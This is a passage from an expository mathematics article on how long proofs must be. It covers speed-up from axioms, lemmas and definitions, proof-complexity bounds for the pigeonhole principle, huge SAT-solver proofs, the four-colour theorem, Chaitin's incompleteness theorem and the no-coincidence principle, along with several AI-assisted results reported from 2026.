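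Friedman (2006), in *Integer Thresholds in FFF*, expects the answer for *c* = 4 to be well under 100. For *c* = 5 there is still a longest sequence, but any proof of this in PA needs at least *A*(10) symbols. Here *A* is a version of the Ackermann function, which grows much like Boolos's *f*. In ACA, a theory that adds sets of numbers to PA, 10,000 symbols are enough, or five pages at about 2,000 symbols a page.

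In another version, each vertex carries a label, embeddings must preserve labels, and the *i*th tree has at most *i* vertices. With three labels there is again a longest sequence. Friedman (2006), in *Sigma01/optimal/size*, sketches an argument that any proof of this in a certain theory much stronger than PA has a length in symbols of at least an exponential tower of 1,000 twos. An earlier post, *length of proofs*, gives the same bound for six labels and explains that the short proof comes from proving the general theorem for any number of labels in a stronger theory, then setting the number to six. The details of the formal language hardly affect a bound this large. Friedman estimates that allowing more abbreviations might lower the tower from 1,000 twos to 998.

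These statements are about trees rather than proofs, so they are better evidence than Gödel's sentence that even the shortest proof of a theorem in real mathematics can be very long. Still, Friedman was looking for statements with this behaviour, and in the same post called making them more natural the highest priority. Friedman also thought it "morally certain" that similar statements have no feasible proofs in ZFC but have short proofs from large cardinal axioms, which assert that extremely large infinite sets exist. Friedman had not yet proved this.

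### Lemmas

Adding a lemma to a theory does not let it prove anything new. In formal logic, the cut rule allows a proof to establish a lemma *L*, derive the conclusion from *L*, and then drop *L*. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that a procedure can turn any first-order proof with cuts into one without them. The procedure replaces each use of a lemma with a separate copy of the lemma's proof, adapted to the case at hand. If that proof uses other lemmas, their proofs must be copied each time too, so the number of copies multiplies.

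In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems whose proofs stay short with lemmas, but without lemmas grow like a tower of exponentials of increasing height. A similar example uses a property *P* and two premises: 0 has *P*, and if *x* has *P*, so does *x* + 1. Proving that 65,536 has *P* without lemmas takes 65,536 uses of the second premise.

With lemmas, we can define a new property *P*₁, where *x* has *P*₁ if *y* + 2^*x* has *P* whenever *y* has *P*. Then 0 has *P*₁, because adding 2^0 is adding 1. If *x* has *P*₁, so does *x* + 1, because adding 2^*x* twice is the same as adding 2^(*x* + 1). So *P*₁ satisfies the same two premises as *P*, and we can repeat the construction to get *P*₂ from *P*₁, *P*₃ from *P*₂, and so on. After five rounds, we know that 0 has *P*₅. It follows from the definitions that 1 has *P*₄, 2 has *P*₃, 4 has *P*₂, 16 has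 *P*₁ and 65,536 has *P*. A sixth round would reach 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits.

*Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (2000) studies short proofs of this kind that very large numbers are "feasible". A diagram of how the formulas in such a proof depend on one another must contain loops. Removing the loops lengthens the proof by more than any tower of fixed height.

Even with lemmas, a first-order proof of Boolos's inference would be too long to write out. Removing the lemmas from a proof gives a new proof whose length is at most an exponential tower, with a height of roughly the length of the original proof. *f*(5, 5) is larger than the tower for any proof we could write out. The short proof needs the definition of *N*, which first-order logic cannot express from these premises.

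Lemmas also make proofs harder for some programs to find. Designers favour provers that avoid cuts, the inference steps that introduce lemmas, because these provers have far fewer options at each step. Benzmüller and colleagues argue that avoiding cuts also removes some of the shortest proofs from the search, and they recommend controlled use of cuts.

### Definitions

The properties *P*₁ to *P*₅ are easy to write only because they have names. Each definition mentions the previous property twice, so writing *P*₅ in terms of *P* alone would take 32 copies of *P*. Definitions that add no assumptions can always be expanded like this, but the expanded text can be enormous.

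The best-known example comes from Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians who published under one name and tried to build mathematics from a single formal language. A footnote in their 1956 volume on set theory defines the number 1 in abbreviated form. Mathias (1999) calculated in *The ineffable name of 1* that the full expression has 4,523,659,424,929 symbols, plus 1,179,618,517,981 links that show which symbols belong together. At 4 million symbols per book, the expression would fill more than a million books.

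The main cause is how Bourbaki express "there is". Their symbol τ forms a name for some object with a given property, if there is one. To write "some *x* satisfies *R*", they replace every *x* in *R* with that name, which contains all of *R*. Mathias considers a formula of 50 symbols in which *x* occurs twice and *y* five times. Adding "there is a *y*" replaces each *y* with 51 symbols, which makes the formula 300 symbols long and raises the number of *x*s to 12. Adding "there is an *x*" then replaces each *x* with 301 symbols, for a total of 3,900. Adding the phrases in the opposite order gives only 2,400 symbols, although the meaning is the same.

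The first edition had a basic symbol for an ordered pair, but the 1970 edition defined ordered pairs in terms of sets, which made the expression for 1 far longer. The logician Robert Solovay wrote a program and calculated that the expression has about 2.4 × 10^54 symbols under this definition. In the email reporting the result, Solovay (1998) mentions that Mathias had at first estimated 2 × 10^73.

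These figures depend on Bourbaki's choices and do not measure how complicated the number 1 is. Mathias found a definition of 1 in the same language with only 176 symbols and 56 links. It defines 1 as a set with exactly one member. Set theorists usually define 1 as the set whose only member is the empty set.

### Mathematics as compression

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that nested definitions and lemmas distinguish human mathematics from the much larger collection of all valid formal deductions. In their view, people discover and value the parts of mathematics that they can compress.

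Their simplest model is the way we write numbers. With only the symbol 1, writing a number *n* takes *n* symbols. Adding names for ten, a hundred, a thousand and so on cuts this to roughly the number of digits in *n*, and few names are needed. This works because only the total matters, not the order of the ones. For strings in which order matters, they proved that a similarly sparse set of abbreviations shortens the hardest cases by at most a constant factor.

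They then measured an October 2025 version of Lean's library, Mathlib, which has about 460,000 entries. For each definition or theorem, they counted the tokens (words and symbols) in its Lean source. They also calculated how many basic terms it would contain if every reference were replaced with its full contents until none remained. The largest entry, a result in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10^104 terms. Another takes 7 tokens to write and expands to 10^48 terms.

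Some entries rest on about 300 layers of earlier ones. The expanded size roughly doubles with each layer, but the median written size stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at nearly every depth. Authors thus keep each piece short and build new pieces on old ones, much as names for larger powers of ten build on names for smaller ones.

The figure of 10^104 counts a lemma again every time something refers to it, but a formal proof can state the lemma once and cite it, so the figure is not the length of a shortest proof. Any library in which entries refer to the layer below about twice would show the same doubling. The measurements also ignore the order in which an entry uses its references, so they only weakly distinguish a model in which order matters from one in which it doesn't. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that Lean's design and its contributors' choices shape the library. They leave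 open whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would belong to human mathematics if its shortest proof had 10^100 lines.

### What the shorter proof costs

A new axiom shortens proofs whether or not it is true. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem requires only that the old theory cannot prove the new axiom. Even an axiom that contradicts the old ones shortens proofs, though the resulting proofs are worthless. A reader of a short proof from a strong axiom therefore needs some reason to trust the axiom.

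No general method can decide whether a theorem proved with the extra axiom could be proved without it. Carl (2014), in *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms*, derives this from Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem. Suppose a program could decide which theorems of the stronger theory are also provable in the weaker one. For any length *n*, it could list all proofs of up to *n* symbols in the stronger theory, keep those whose conclusions are provable in the weaker theory, and search for a proof of each conclusion there. The length of the longest proof it found would be a computable limit on how long the proofs need to be without the axiom, and the theorem rules out such a limit. In particular, no program can decide which theorems of ZFC have proofs that avoid the axiom of choice.

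The short proofs about *f*(5, 5) and about labelled trees also rely on a type of definition that some mathematicians reject. Boolos's proof defines *N* by referring to all properties, including the property of being in *N*. Definitions that refer to a collection containing the thing they define are called impredicative. Friedman describes the short proof for six labels as standard but clearly impredicative, and states that no short proof exists without such methods. Someone who rejects these methods can still accept that a proof too long to write down would establish the result, but needs some other reason to believe that this proof exists.

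Ordinary lemmas and definitions require no such trust, because in principle we can always expand them. But someone has to think of them, and readers have to learn them. In Aksenov and colleagues' model, people can remember only a limited number of concepts, so a good definition must save enough work to justify learning it.

A well-organised library can reduce how much a reader has to learn. Mathlib constructs the real numbers from Cauchy sequences, which are sequences of fractions whose terms get arbitrarily close together. According to *Lean Census* (2026), nearly all of the rest of the library uses only a few standard properties of the real numbers, such as the rules of arithmetic and the absence of gaps. A reader who knows those properties can follow later proofs without learning the construction. Finding a list of properties strong enough to replace a construction can require new mathematics.

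## Are there ordinary theorems whose only known proofs are huge?

Some ordinary theorems have no known proof except a computer file of many gigabytes or terabytes. Nobody has shown that they need such long proofs. For ordinary theorems, researchers can usually rule out short proofs only in a weak proof system. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole.

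### The pigeonhole principle

If *n* + 1 pigeons fly into *n* holes, at least two must share a hole. To give this problem to a solver, we use one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, and the variable is true if that pigeon is in that hole. One clause for each pigeon requires it to be in some hole, and the other clauses forbid any two pigeons from sharing a hole. Four pigeons and three holes need 12 variables and 22 clauses, and no assignment satisfies them all.

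Resolution proves this by deriving new clauses. It infers "*A* or *B*" from "*A* or *x*" and "*B* or not *x*", because *A* must hold if *x* is false and *B* must hold if *x* is true. A proof is complete when it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle has a number of steps exponential in *n*. A clause can only list alternatives, so resolution has no compact way to express how many holes are full.

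Stephen Cook had already found a short proof in the 1970s by allowing new variables. Suppose *n* + 1 pigeons fit into *n* holes without sharing. Then *n* pigeons fit into *n* − 1 holes, because we can remove the last pigeon and the last hole, and move any other pigeon in that hole to the one the removed pigeon left. Repeating this eventually puts two pigeons into one hole without sharing, which is impossible. New variables describe the positions after each round, and the proof needs only about *n*³/3 of them.

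Each new variable's definition uses three earlier ones, so writing everything in terms of the original variables would triple the length of the formulas in each round. Frege systems, which resemble the propositional logic in textbooks, have no such abbreviations, but Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that they too have proofs of polynomial size. His proof uses formulas for the binary digits of the number of pigeon-hole pairs in use. That number would have to be at least *n* + 1, because every pigeon has a hole, and at most *n*, because no hole has two pigeons.

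Researchers have since studied systems between resolution and Frege systems. One is resolution over parities, in which each line is a list of alternatives, each stating that the sum of certain variables is odd or even. Braun (2026) proved in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* that this system also needs exponentially long proofs of that version of the principle, which has *n* = 2^ℓ holes and uses ℓ binary digits to specify each pigeon's hole. When ℓ is at least 32, every proof has more than e^(*n*/(32768ℓ²)) lines. In the smallest case covered, with about 4.3 billion holes, that is more than 10^55 lines, although about 4 × 10^28 clauses are enough to state the problem. Braun had substantial help from Claude and GPT models, and Lean has checked the main results. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) describes the result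 as an AI-assisted breakthrough and the first superpolynomial bound for this system.

Researchers have no such bound for the next natural system, AC⁰[*p*]-Frege, whose formulas have a fixed depth of nesting but can also count modulo a prime *p*. *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems* (2026) reduces the question for the pigeonhole principle to finding a lower bound on one probability.

### Could some proof system always give short proofs?

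A tautology is a propositional formula that is true under every assignment, so negating a list of clauses that no assignment satisfies gives a tautology. In their 1979 paper, Cook and Robert Reckhow asked whether some proof system gives every tautology a proof of polynomial length. They showed that such a system exists if and only if NP = coNP.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. In coNP, every "no" has one. Deciding whether a formula is a tautology is in coNP, because a single assignment that makes the formula false certifies a "no". The theorem then follows in two steps:

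1. Suppose some system gives every tautology a short proof. These proofs certify the "yes" answers, so the tautology problem is also in NP. Every problem in coNP translates quickly into a question about tautologies, so NP = coNP.
2. Suppose NP = coNP. Then every tautology has a short certificate that it is one. A method for checking these certificates is itself a proof system, even if it looks nothing like logic.

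Most complexity theorists expect that NP ≠ coNP. If they are right, every proof system has some family of tautologies whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial. NP ≠ coNP would also imply that P ≠ NP.

In 1989 Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák asked a related question, whether there is an optimal proof system. Proofs in such a system would be at most polynomially longer than those in any other. They conjectured that there is none, but the question is still open. If an optimal system exists, researchers need to prove lower bounds only for that one, as *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) points out.

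They also connected the question to the finite consistency statements Con(*n*). No optimal system exists if and only if, for every suitable theory *S*, there is a consistent theory with finitely many axioms whose statements Con(*n*) have no short proofs in *S*. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) sketches part of the argument. Suppose *P* is an optimal system and *U* is any consistent theory. A second system works like *P* but also accepts a row of *n* ones as a proof that *U* has no contradiction within *n* symbols. Because *U* is consistent, the new rule proves only truths, so this is a legitimate proof system. Since *P* is optimal, it must have proofs of length polynomial in *n* for the same statements.

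A proof that no optimal system exists would also show that NP ≠ coNP, which Egidy (2026), in *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems*, says seems "completely out of reach". Khaniki asked in 2024 whether, if no optimal system exists, some program could take any proof system and return a stronger one. Egidy showed that no proof of a yes answer can relativize. A proof relativizes if it still works when all programs can get answers from an outside source, whatever that source is. Many standard arguments in complexity theory do relativize.

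AI systems solved several famous problems in complexity theory in 2026, but not these. In November, Anthropic released a Lean-checked proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof shows that computing the permanent, a function of a matrix that resembles the determinant, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that there are no good approaches to proving P ≠ NP itself, and he does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". One reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research, and that nobody can be so sure what that would achieve.

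Another 2026 result does affect proof length. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, deciding whether a list of clauses in *n* variables, with three variables per clause, can all be satisfied at once takes at least 2^(δ*n*) steps for some fixed δ above 0. In October OpenAI announced a refutation, based on a faster algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments, and reported that Lean had verified the result. If the count is zero, the record of the run is a proof that the clauses can't all be satisfied. So in a suitable proof system, every unsatisfiable list of such clauses has a proof whose length grows more slowly than 2^(δ*n*) for every fixed δ above 0.

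This makes no difference to any proof that people could write down. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, worked out the constants that OpenAI's paper left out. When there are at most a few clauses per variable, the guaranteed running time beats trying every assignment only if the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the algorithm is an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Szeider also checked the statement that OpenAI reports as verified in Lean, and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

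### Proofs found by solvers

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for determining whether we can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple has a single colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that we cannot, because such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

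Their method, cube-and-conquer, splits the search into a huge number of cases and gives each to a solver. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. At 2,000 characters a page, this would fill about 100 billion pages. They published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes that anyone can use to rebuild the proof. Graham accepted the result and paid the prize.

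*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the work with a formally verified checker. The solver needed 508 days of processor time and wrote a 175-terabyte proof. Converting the proof to a more detailed format, which is easier to check, expanded it to 389 terabytes, and checking the expanded version took 2,608 days of processor time. The size of such a proof therefore depends partly on the file format. The checker could not confirm that the clauses correctly express the problem about triples.

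An even longer proof concerns colouring the whole numbers from 1 to *n* so that whenever *a* + *b* = *c*, the three numbers do not all have the same colour (*a* and *b* may be equal). With two colours, this is possible for 1 to 4, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue, but not for 1 to 5. In 2017 Marijn Heule showed that with five colours it is possible up to 160 but not up to 161, so 160 is the fifth Schur number. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) gives the size of the proof as two petabytes, ten times that of the proof about triples. A formally verified checker took about 36 years of processor time to confirm it.

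A short argument, which goes back to Issai Schur in 1916, already shows that five colours must fail by 326:

1. Among 326 numbers in five colours, at least 66 share a colour, say red. Subtract the smallest red number from the other 65. None of the differences can be red, because a red difference plus the smallest red number would equal another red number.
2. The 65 differences therefore have only four colours, so at least 17 share one. Subtracting the smallest of these from the rest gives 16 new differences, which cannot have that colour. They cannot be red either, because each is also a difference between two of the original red numbers.
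3. In the same way, at least 6 of the 16 share a third colour, which gives 5 differences in two colours. At least 3 of these share a colour, which gives 2 differences in the last colour.
4. The difference between these two numbers cannot have any of the five colours, which is a contradiction.

This proof uses the pigeonhole principle at each step. It fits on half a page and works for any number of colours, with a different limit for each. The two-petabyte proof is needed only to lower the limit from 326 to 161.

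Nobody has shown that a proof of the exact value must be nearly this long. Haken's bound does not apply, because it covers only resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle. DRAT, the format of the Pythagorean triples proof, allows new variables and so permits short proofs of that principle. Someone who found the right definitions might shorten these proofs too. In 2016, though, no argument like Schur's was known for the triples, so the computation was the only proof even that every red-and-blue colouring must eventually fail.

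Geometry has a similar example. A set of points is in general position if no three lie on a line, and an empty hexagon is a convex hexagon with its corners in the set and no other point of the set inside. In 2006 Tobias Gerken and Carlos Nicolás independently proved that every large enough set in general position contains one. Heule and Scheucher (2024), in *Happy Ending*, used a solver to show that 30 points are always enough. Some sets of 29 have no empty hexagon, so 30 is the smallest number that works. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024) describes a formal verification of this result.

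### The Erdős discrepancy problem

Another problem has both a huge machine proof and a readable proof, so it is a good test of what each provides. Take an infinite sequence in which every term is +1 or −1. Choose a step *d* and add up the terms in positions *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on, stopping wherever you like. In the 1930s Paul Erdős conjectured that for every such sequence and every limit *C*, some step and stopping point give a total greater than *C* or less than −*C*.

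For *C* = 1 there is an easy proof that the limit fails within 12 terms. Suppose that no total goes beyond 1 in either direction. The sum of an even number of terms is even, so it must be 0. For every step, the second term is therefore the opposite of the first, the fourth is the opposite of the third, and so on. If term 1 is +1, the other terms follow:

| Term | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | opposite of term 1, with step 1 |
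| 4 | +1 | opposite of term 2, with step 2 |
| 3 | −1 | opposite of term 4, with step 1 |
| 6 | +1 | opposite of term 3, with step 3 |
| 5 | −1 | opposite of term 6, with step 1 |
| 10 | +1 | opposite of term 5, with step 5 |
| 9 | −1 | opposite of term 10, with step 1 |
| 12 | +1 | opposite of term 9, with step 3 |

But with step 6, term 12 must be the opposite of term 6, so it is −1. If term 1 is −1, every sign flips and the same contradiction follows.

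For *C* = 2, the online Polymath collaboration had found sequences of 1,124 terms that stay within the limit. Konev and Lisitsa (2014), in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*, encoded the problem for a solver. The solver found a sequence of 1,160 terms that stays within the limit and proved that no sequence of 1,161 terms does. The certificate for that proof was about 13 gigabytes.

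The next year, Terence Tao proved the whole conjecture, for every *C*, building on the Polymath project's work. His proof is an ordinary number theory paper that specialists can read. It shows that for each *C* some length is too long, but not that for *C* = 2 this length is 1,161. The only known proof of the exact number was still a computer search. For *C* = 3, *On the Erdos Discrepancy Problem* (2014) raised the best lower bound on the length of such sequences from 17,001 to 127,646, and Tao's theorem does not give their maximum length.

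So a huge first proof does not mean that the general theorem lacks a readable one. But the readable proof proved a different statement from the certificate. The solver proofs about Schur numbers and hexagons also give exact numbers that the readable proofs do not determine.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is harder to explain in this way because it has no unusual number to calculate. Four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours, provided each country is a single connected region. Francis Guthrie noticed this in 1852 while colouring a map of English counties. Every correct proof so far uses a computer.

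The basic method comes from Alfred Kempe, who published a supposed proof in 1879. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Some country in it has at most five neighbours. Remove that country, and four colours are enough for the rest. The task is to put it back:

- With three neighbours or fewer, at least one colour is free.
- With four neighbours coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order, follow the chain of red and blue countries that starts at the red neighbour. If it does not reach the blue neighbour, swap red and blue along it, which frees red. If it does, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so a swap of green and yellow starting at the green neighbour frees green.
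- With five neighbours, Kempe made two swaps. In 1890 Percy Heawood found that they can interfere with each other.

Later proofs replace the single country with larger clusters, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. Each proof needs a list of reducible configurations such that every counterexample must contain at least one of them. To show that a list is complete, mathematicians give each country a score of 6 minus its number of neighbours. The total is positive, so however they move the scores between nearby countries, some country ends with a positive score. They then check that one of the listed configurations always lies near such a country.

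In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the first correct proof this way, which started a dispute about whether it counted as a proof. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that they first reduced their list to 1,936 configurations and then to 1,482. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026) gives 1,834 for the published proof. *The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1994) simplified the argument and needed 633. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, whose kernel checked both the reasoning and the computation.

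The latest proof, in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), has a much longer list of reducible configurations. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues wanted a faster way to colour maps. Earlier proofs guarantee one reducible configuration at a time, so colouring *n* countries takes about *n*² steps. The new proof guarantees a number proportional to *n* that do not touch, so a program can remove them together and colour the map in about *n* log *n* steps.

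| Proof | Configurations | Main gain |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1976 | 1,482 in the final list | first correct proof |
| Robertson and colleagues, published in 1997 | 633 | simpler proof, colouring in about *n*² steps |
| Steinberger, 2010 | 2,822 | uses only the simplest kind of reducibility |
| Inoue and colleagues, 2026 | 8,202 | colouring in about *n* log *n* steps |

The number of configurations is a poor measure of progress, because the longer lists prove more or use simpler methods. Inoue and colleagues also had to cover more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods. Their programs group these so that a machine with 256 cores can run all the checks within a couple of hours. They use a computer where code is easier to understand than a case analysis by hand, and they intend people to read everything except the runs of the programs. Nobody has formalised this proof. Inoue and colleagues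 explain that doing so would require a proof assistant with a formal account of C++ and its libraries, and the computation is much larger than Gonthier's.

Robin Thomas, who worked on the 633-configuration proof, wrote in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result is "not yet fully understood". Carsten Thomassen, one of the mathematicians behind the 2026 proof, told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof without a computer. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) suggests one possible route, using ideas from topology to define a new kind of reducibility. So far the method has handled one configuration, the Birkhoff diamond, using a supercomputer. Repeating the calculation for the other 632 would give another computer proof without any new theory. But if a version of the method worked for a single country with five neighbours, it would fix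 the one case that Kempe got wrong, and the long list of configurations would no longer be needed.

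## Must a true pattern have a short explanation?

Nobody knows whether every striking pattern in mathematics has a short explanation. Some mathematicians think simple facts can be true for no reason, while others think a large enough coincidence always has a reason. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the best-known examples of facts without a reason are about the absence of a pattern.

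An explanation is not the same as a proof. The twelfth decimal digits of π and *e* are both 9. Calculating the digits proves this, but nothing connects them. *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* argues that mathematical facts are coincidental when they have no common explanation, even though each is necessarily true.

An explanation can also come before a proof. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a 2025 post from the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, gives the example that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. A rough reason is that the two remainders split evenly in a count that includes both primes and their squares. The squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1, so more of the primes themselves leave remainder 3. When the post appeared, the known proof assumed strong forms of the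 Riemann hypothesis.

### Chaitin's theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved that every sound theory with enough arithmetic has a limit *c* such that the theory cannot prove, for any particular string, that its complexity is above *c*. The proof is short:

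1. Write a program that goes through all proofs in the theory until it finds one that some string has complexity above 20,000 bits. The program then prints that string.
2. Suppose this program has fewer than 20,000 bits. If it is longer, use a larger limit. Writing the limit into the program takes only as many bits as the limit has binary digits, so a large enough limit always exceeds the program's length.
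3. If the program found such a proof, it would print a string with complexity above 20,000 bits. But the program is itself a shorter description of that string, which is a contradiction. So the theory has no such proof.

Yet almost all long strings have a complexity above the limit. There are fewer than 2^20001 programs of 20,000 bits or less, so they can print fewer than one in 2^99 of all 20,100-bit strings. If you toss a coin 20,100 times and write down the results, you will almost certainly get a string for which "this has complexity above 20,000 bits" is true but unprovable in the theory.

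Chaitin (1982) concluded more broadly, in *Godel's Theorem and Information*, that a theorem containing more information than the axioms cannot follow from them. He also defined Ω, the probability that a certain universal computer halts when coin tosses supply its program. No theory can determine more than finitely many of Ω's binary digits, which he called "true by no reason".

Critics accept the theorem but reject this reading of it. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) showed that the lowest possible limit for a theory depends on how one numbers the programs, and does not measure the theory's strength. Under one legitimate numbering, the limit is 0 for both ZFC and very weak theories of arithmetic. Complicated axioms need not be powerful either. *Exploring Randomness and The Unknowable* (Raatikainen, 2001), a review of two of Chaitin's books, gives the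 example of an enormously complex list of axioms of the form *n* < *n* + 1, each for a single number. The single axiom "*x* < *x* + 1 for all *x*" is far simpler and proves more. The logician Torkel Franzén made similar criticisms in a 2005 book on misuses of Gödel's theorem.

Raatikainen also replies that the digits of Ω do have a reason, because they depend on which programs halt. Chaitin sometimes used "no reason" more narrowly, to mean that no simpler axioms imply the fact. But Raatikainen points out in *interpretation of Chaitin's work* that many beautiful and simple theorems would then be true for no reason, since they follow only from axioms more complex than themselves. The choice of computer also affects which digits of Ω can be determined. *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness* (Calude, 2002) discusses a computer designed by Robert Solovay for which ZFC,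 if its arithmetical theorems are true, cannot determine even one digit. *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Porter, 2021) proposes a new defence of Chaitin's claims.

Even if Chaitin is right, the theorem does not give an example of a pattern without an explanation. Its unprovable statements are that particular strings have no short description, meaning no pattern that a short program could use.

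### Dyson's and Conway's examples

In 2005 the physicist and mathematician Freeman Dyson proposed a much simpler candidate on the website Edge: reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5. For example, 131,072 is a power of 2, but its reverse, 270,131, is not a power of 5.

Dyson believed this because the digits of large powers of 2 look random. Suppose the reverse of a power of 2 with *d* digits is equally likely to be any of the 9 × 10^(*d*−1) numbers with *d* digits. At most four powers of 2 and two powers of 5 have *d* digits, so there are at most eight possible matches. For ten digits, the chance of a match is at most 0.89 in a billion, and each further digit divides this bound by ten. The chances for all powers of 2 above a billion add up to less than one in a billion, and the smaller powers are easy to check.

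Dyson also thought that this randomness makes the statement unprovable, because a proof would need some regularity in the digits. This part of the argument is weaker, because the same statement with powers of 3 instead of powers of 5 looks just as random but has an easy proof. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, and reversing the digits doesn't change the sum. No power of 2 is divisible by 3, so reversing one cannot give a power of 3. Someone might find a less obvious regularity that settles Dyson's version.

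*The Trevisan Award and the Decimal Digits of Powers of 2* (Aaronson, 2026) gives Fermat's Last Theorem as a precedent. A similar counting argument makes the theorem almost certain for exponents of 4 and above, but Andrew Wiles's proof is unrelated to it.

Dyson's statement was still unproved when Aaronson wrote in May 2026, and so was the answer to his eight-year-old son's question about which powers of 2 can be doubled without carrying. The only known examples are 1, 2, 4, 32 and 1,024. To avoid carrying, every digit must be below 5, and each digit has about a one in two chance of that. The chance of another example anywhere beyond 2^1000 is therefore about 1 in 10^90. Paul Crowley has checked every power of 2 with an exponent up to 10^21 and found no others.

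Conway's *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* (2013) describes a similar problem. A sequence starts with 8. An even number n is followed by 3n/2, and an odd number n is followed by 3n/4, rounded to the nearest whole number. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34. The question is whether it ever returns to 8.

If even and odd numbers are equally common in the sequence, it grows by about 6% per step on average. After 200,000 steps it has passed 10^5000. Conway calls it "probvious", short for probabilistically obvious, that the sequence never returns to its starting number, but he believes that no proof of this exists. At every stage there is a tiny chance of a return, and no known fact rules it out. Conway admits that the averages can mislead. A sequence through 82 fell by a factor of more than 2^16 over a stretch where the average growth rate would have given a rise by a factor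 of almost 2^19.

Conway proved that some problems of this general type are unsettleable, meaning that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor disprove the answer. His proof uses a sequence whose rules encode a search for a contradiction in the axioms, so it depends on Gödel's theorem. The sequence from 8 has no such search built in, and Conway's view of it is only a conjecture. It would also be very hard to confirm. If the sequence returned to 8, a finite calculation would show it, so a proof that nobody can settle the question would also prove that the sequence never returns, which would settle it.

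### The no-coincidence principle

*What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) defends what looks like the opposite view. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. An example is *e*^(π√163), which equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925… Most such expressions are not close to a whole number, so this looks like a coincidence of about one in a million million. But number theory gives a series for this number that starts with the whole number 640,320³ + 744, and all the later terms are tiny.

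Gowers uses the principle to explain why mathematicians believe things they cannot prove. For example, they expect every sequence of digits to appear in π as often as it would in random digits. If some digit were more common than the others, there would have to be a reason, and for most imaginable reasons the bias would show up within the first million digits. Nobody has found any sign of a bias in 62.8 trillion digits. In Gowers's view, a mathematician who calls a statement "probably true" is judging that no reason exists for it to be false.

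This is compatible with Dyson's example. A power of 2 whose digits reversed to form a power of 5 would be a remarkable coincidence and would need a reason, but we would expect no such power to exist. Gowers credits the number theorist Don Zagier with the related observation that many problems in number theory are hard because they ask for a proof that nothing surprising happens.

The evidence for the principle is mathematical experience, and Gowers applies the principle only to natural statements. *Opinion 90* calls the belief that every coincidence has a reason unproved and unprovable. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) uses Gowers's account to argue that mathematicians' confidence in their methods is hard to reconcile with what complexity theory shows about finding proofs. In 2023 Gowers gave the Riemann hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true. The Lean-checked proof that the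 mathematician Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude produced in November 2026 shows that it is true, but one success is weak support for a general principle. The principle also doesn't limit how long a reason can be.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's post turns the principle into a precise conjecture that does include such a limit. The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which take 3*n* bits as input and return 3*n* bits. Every gate can be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit *C* has the property *P* if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

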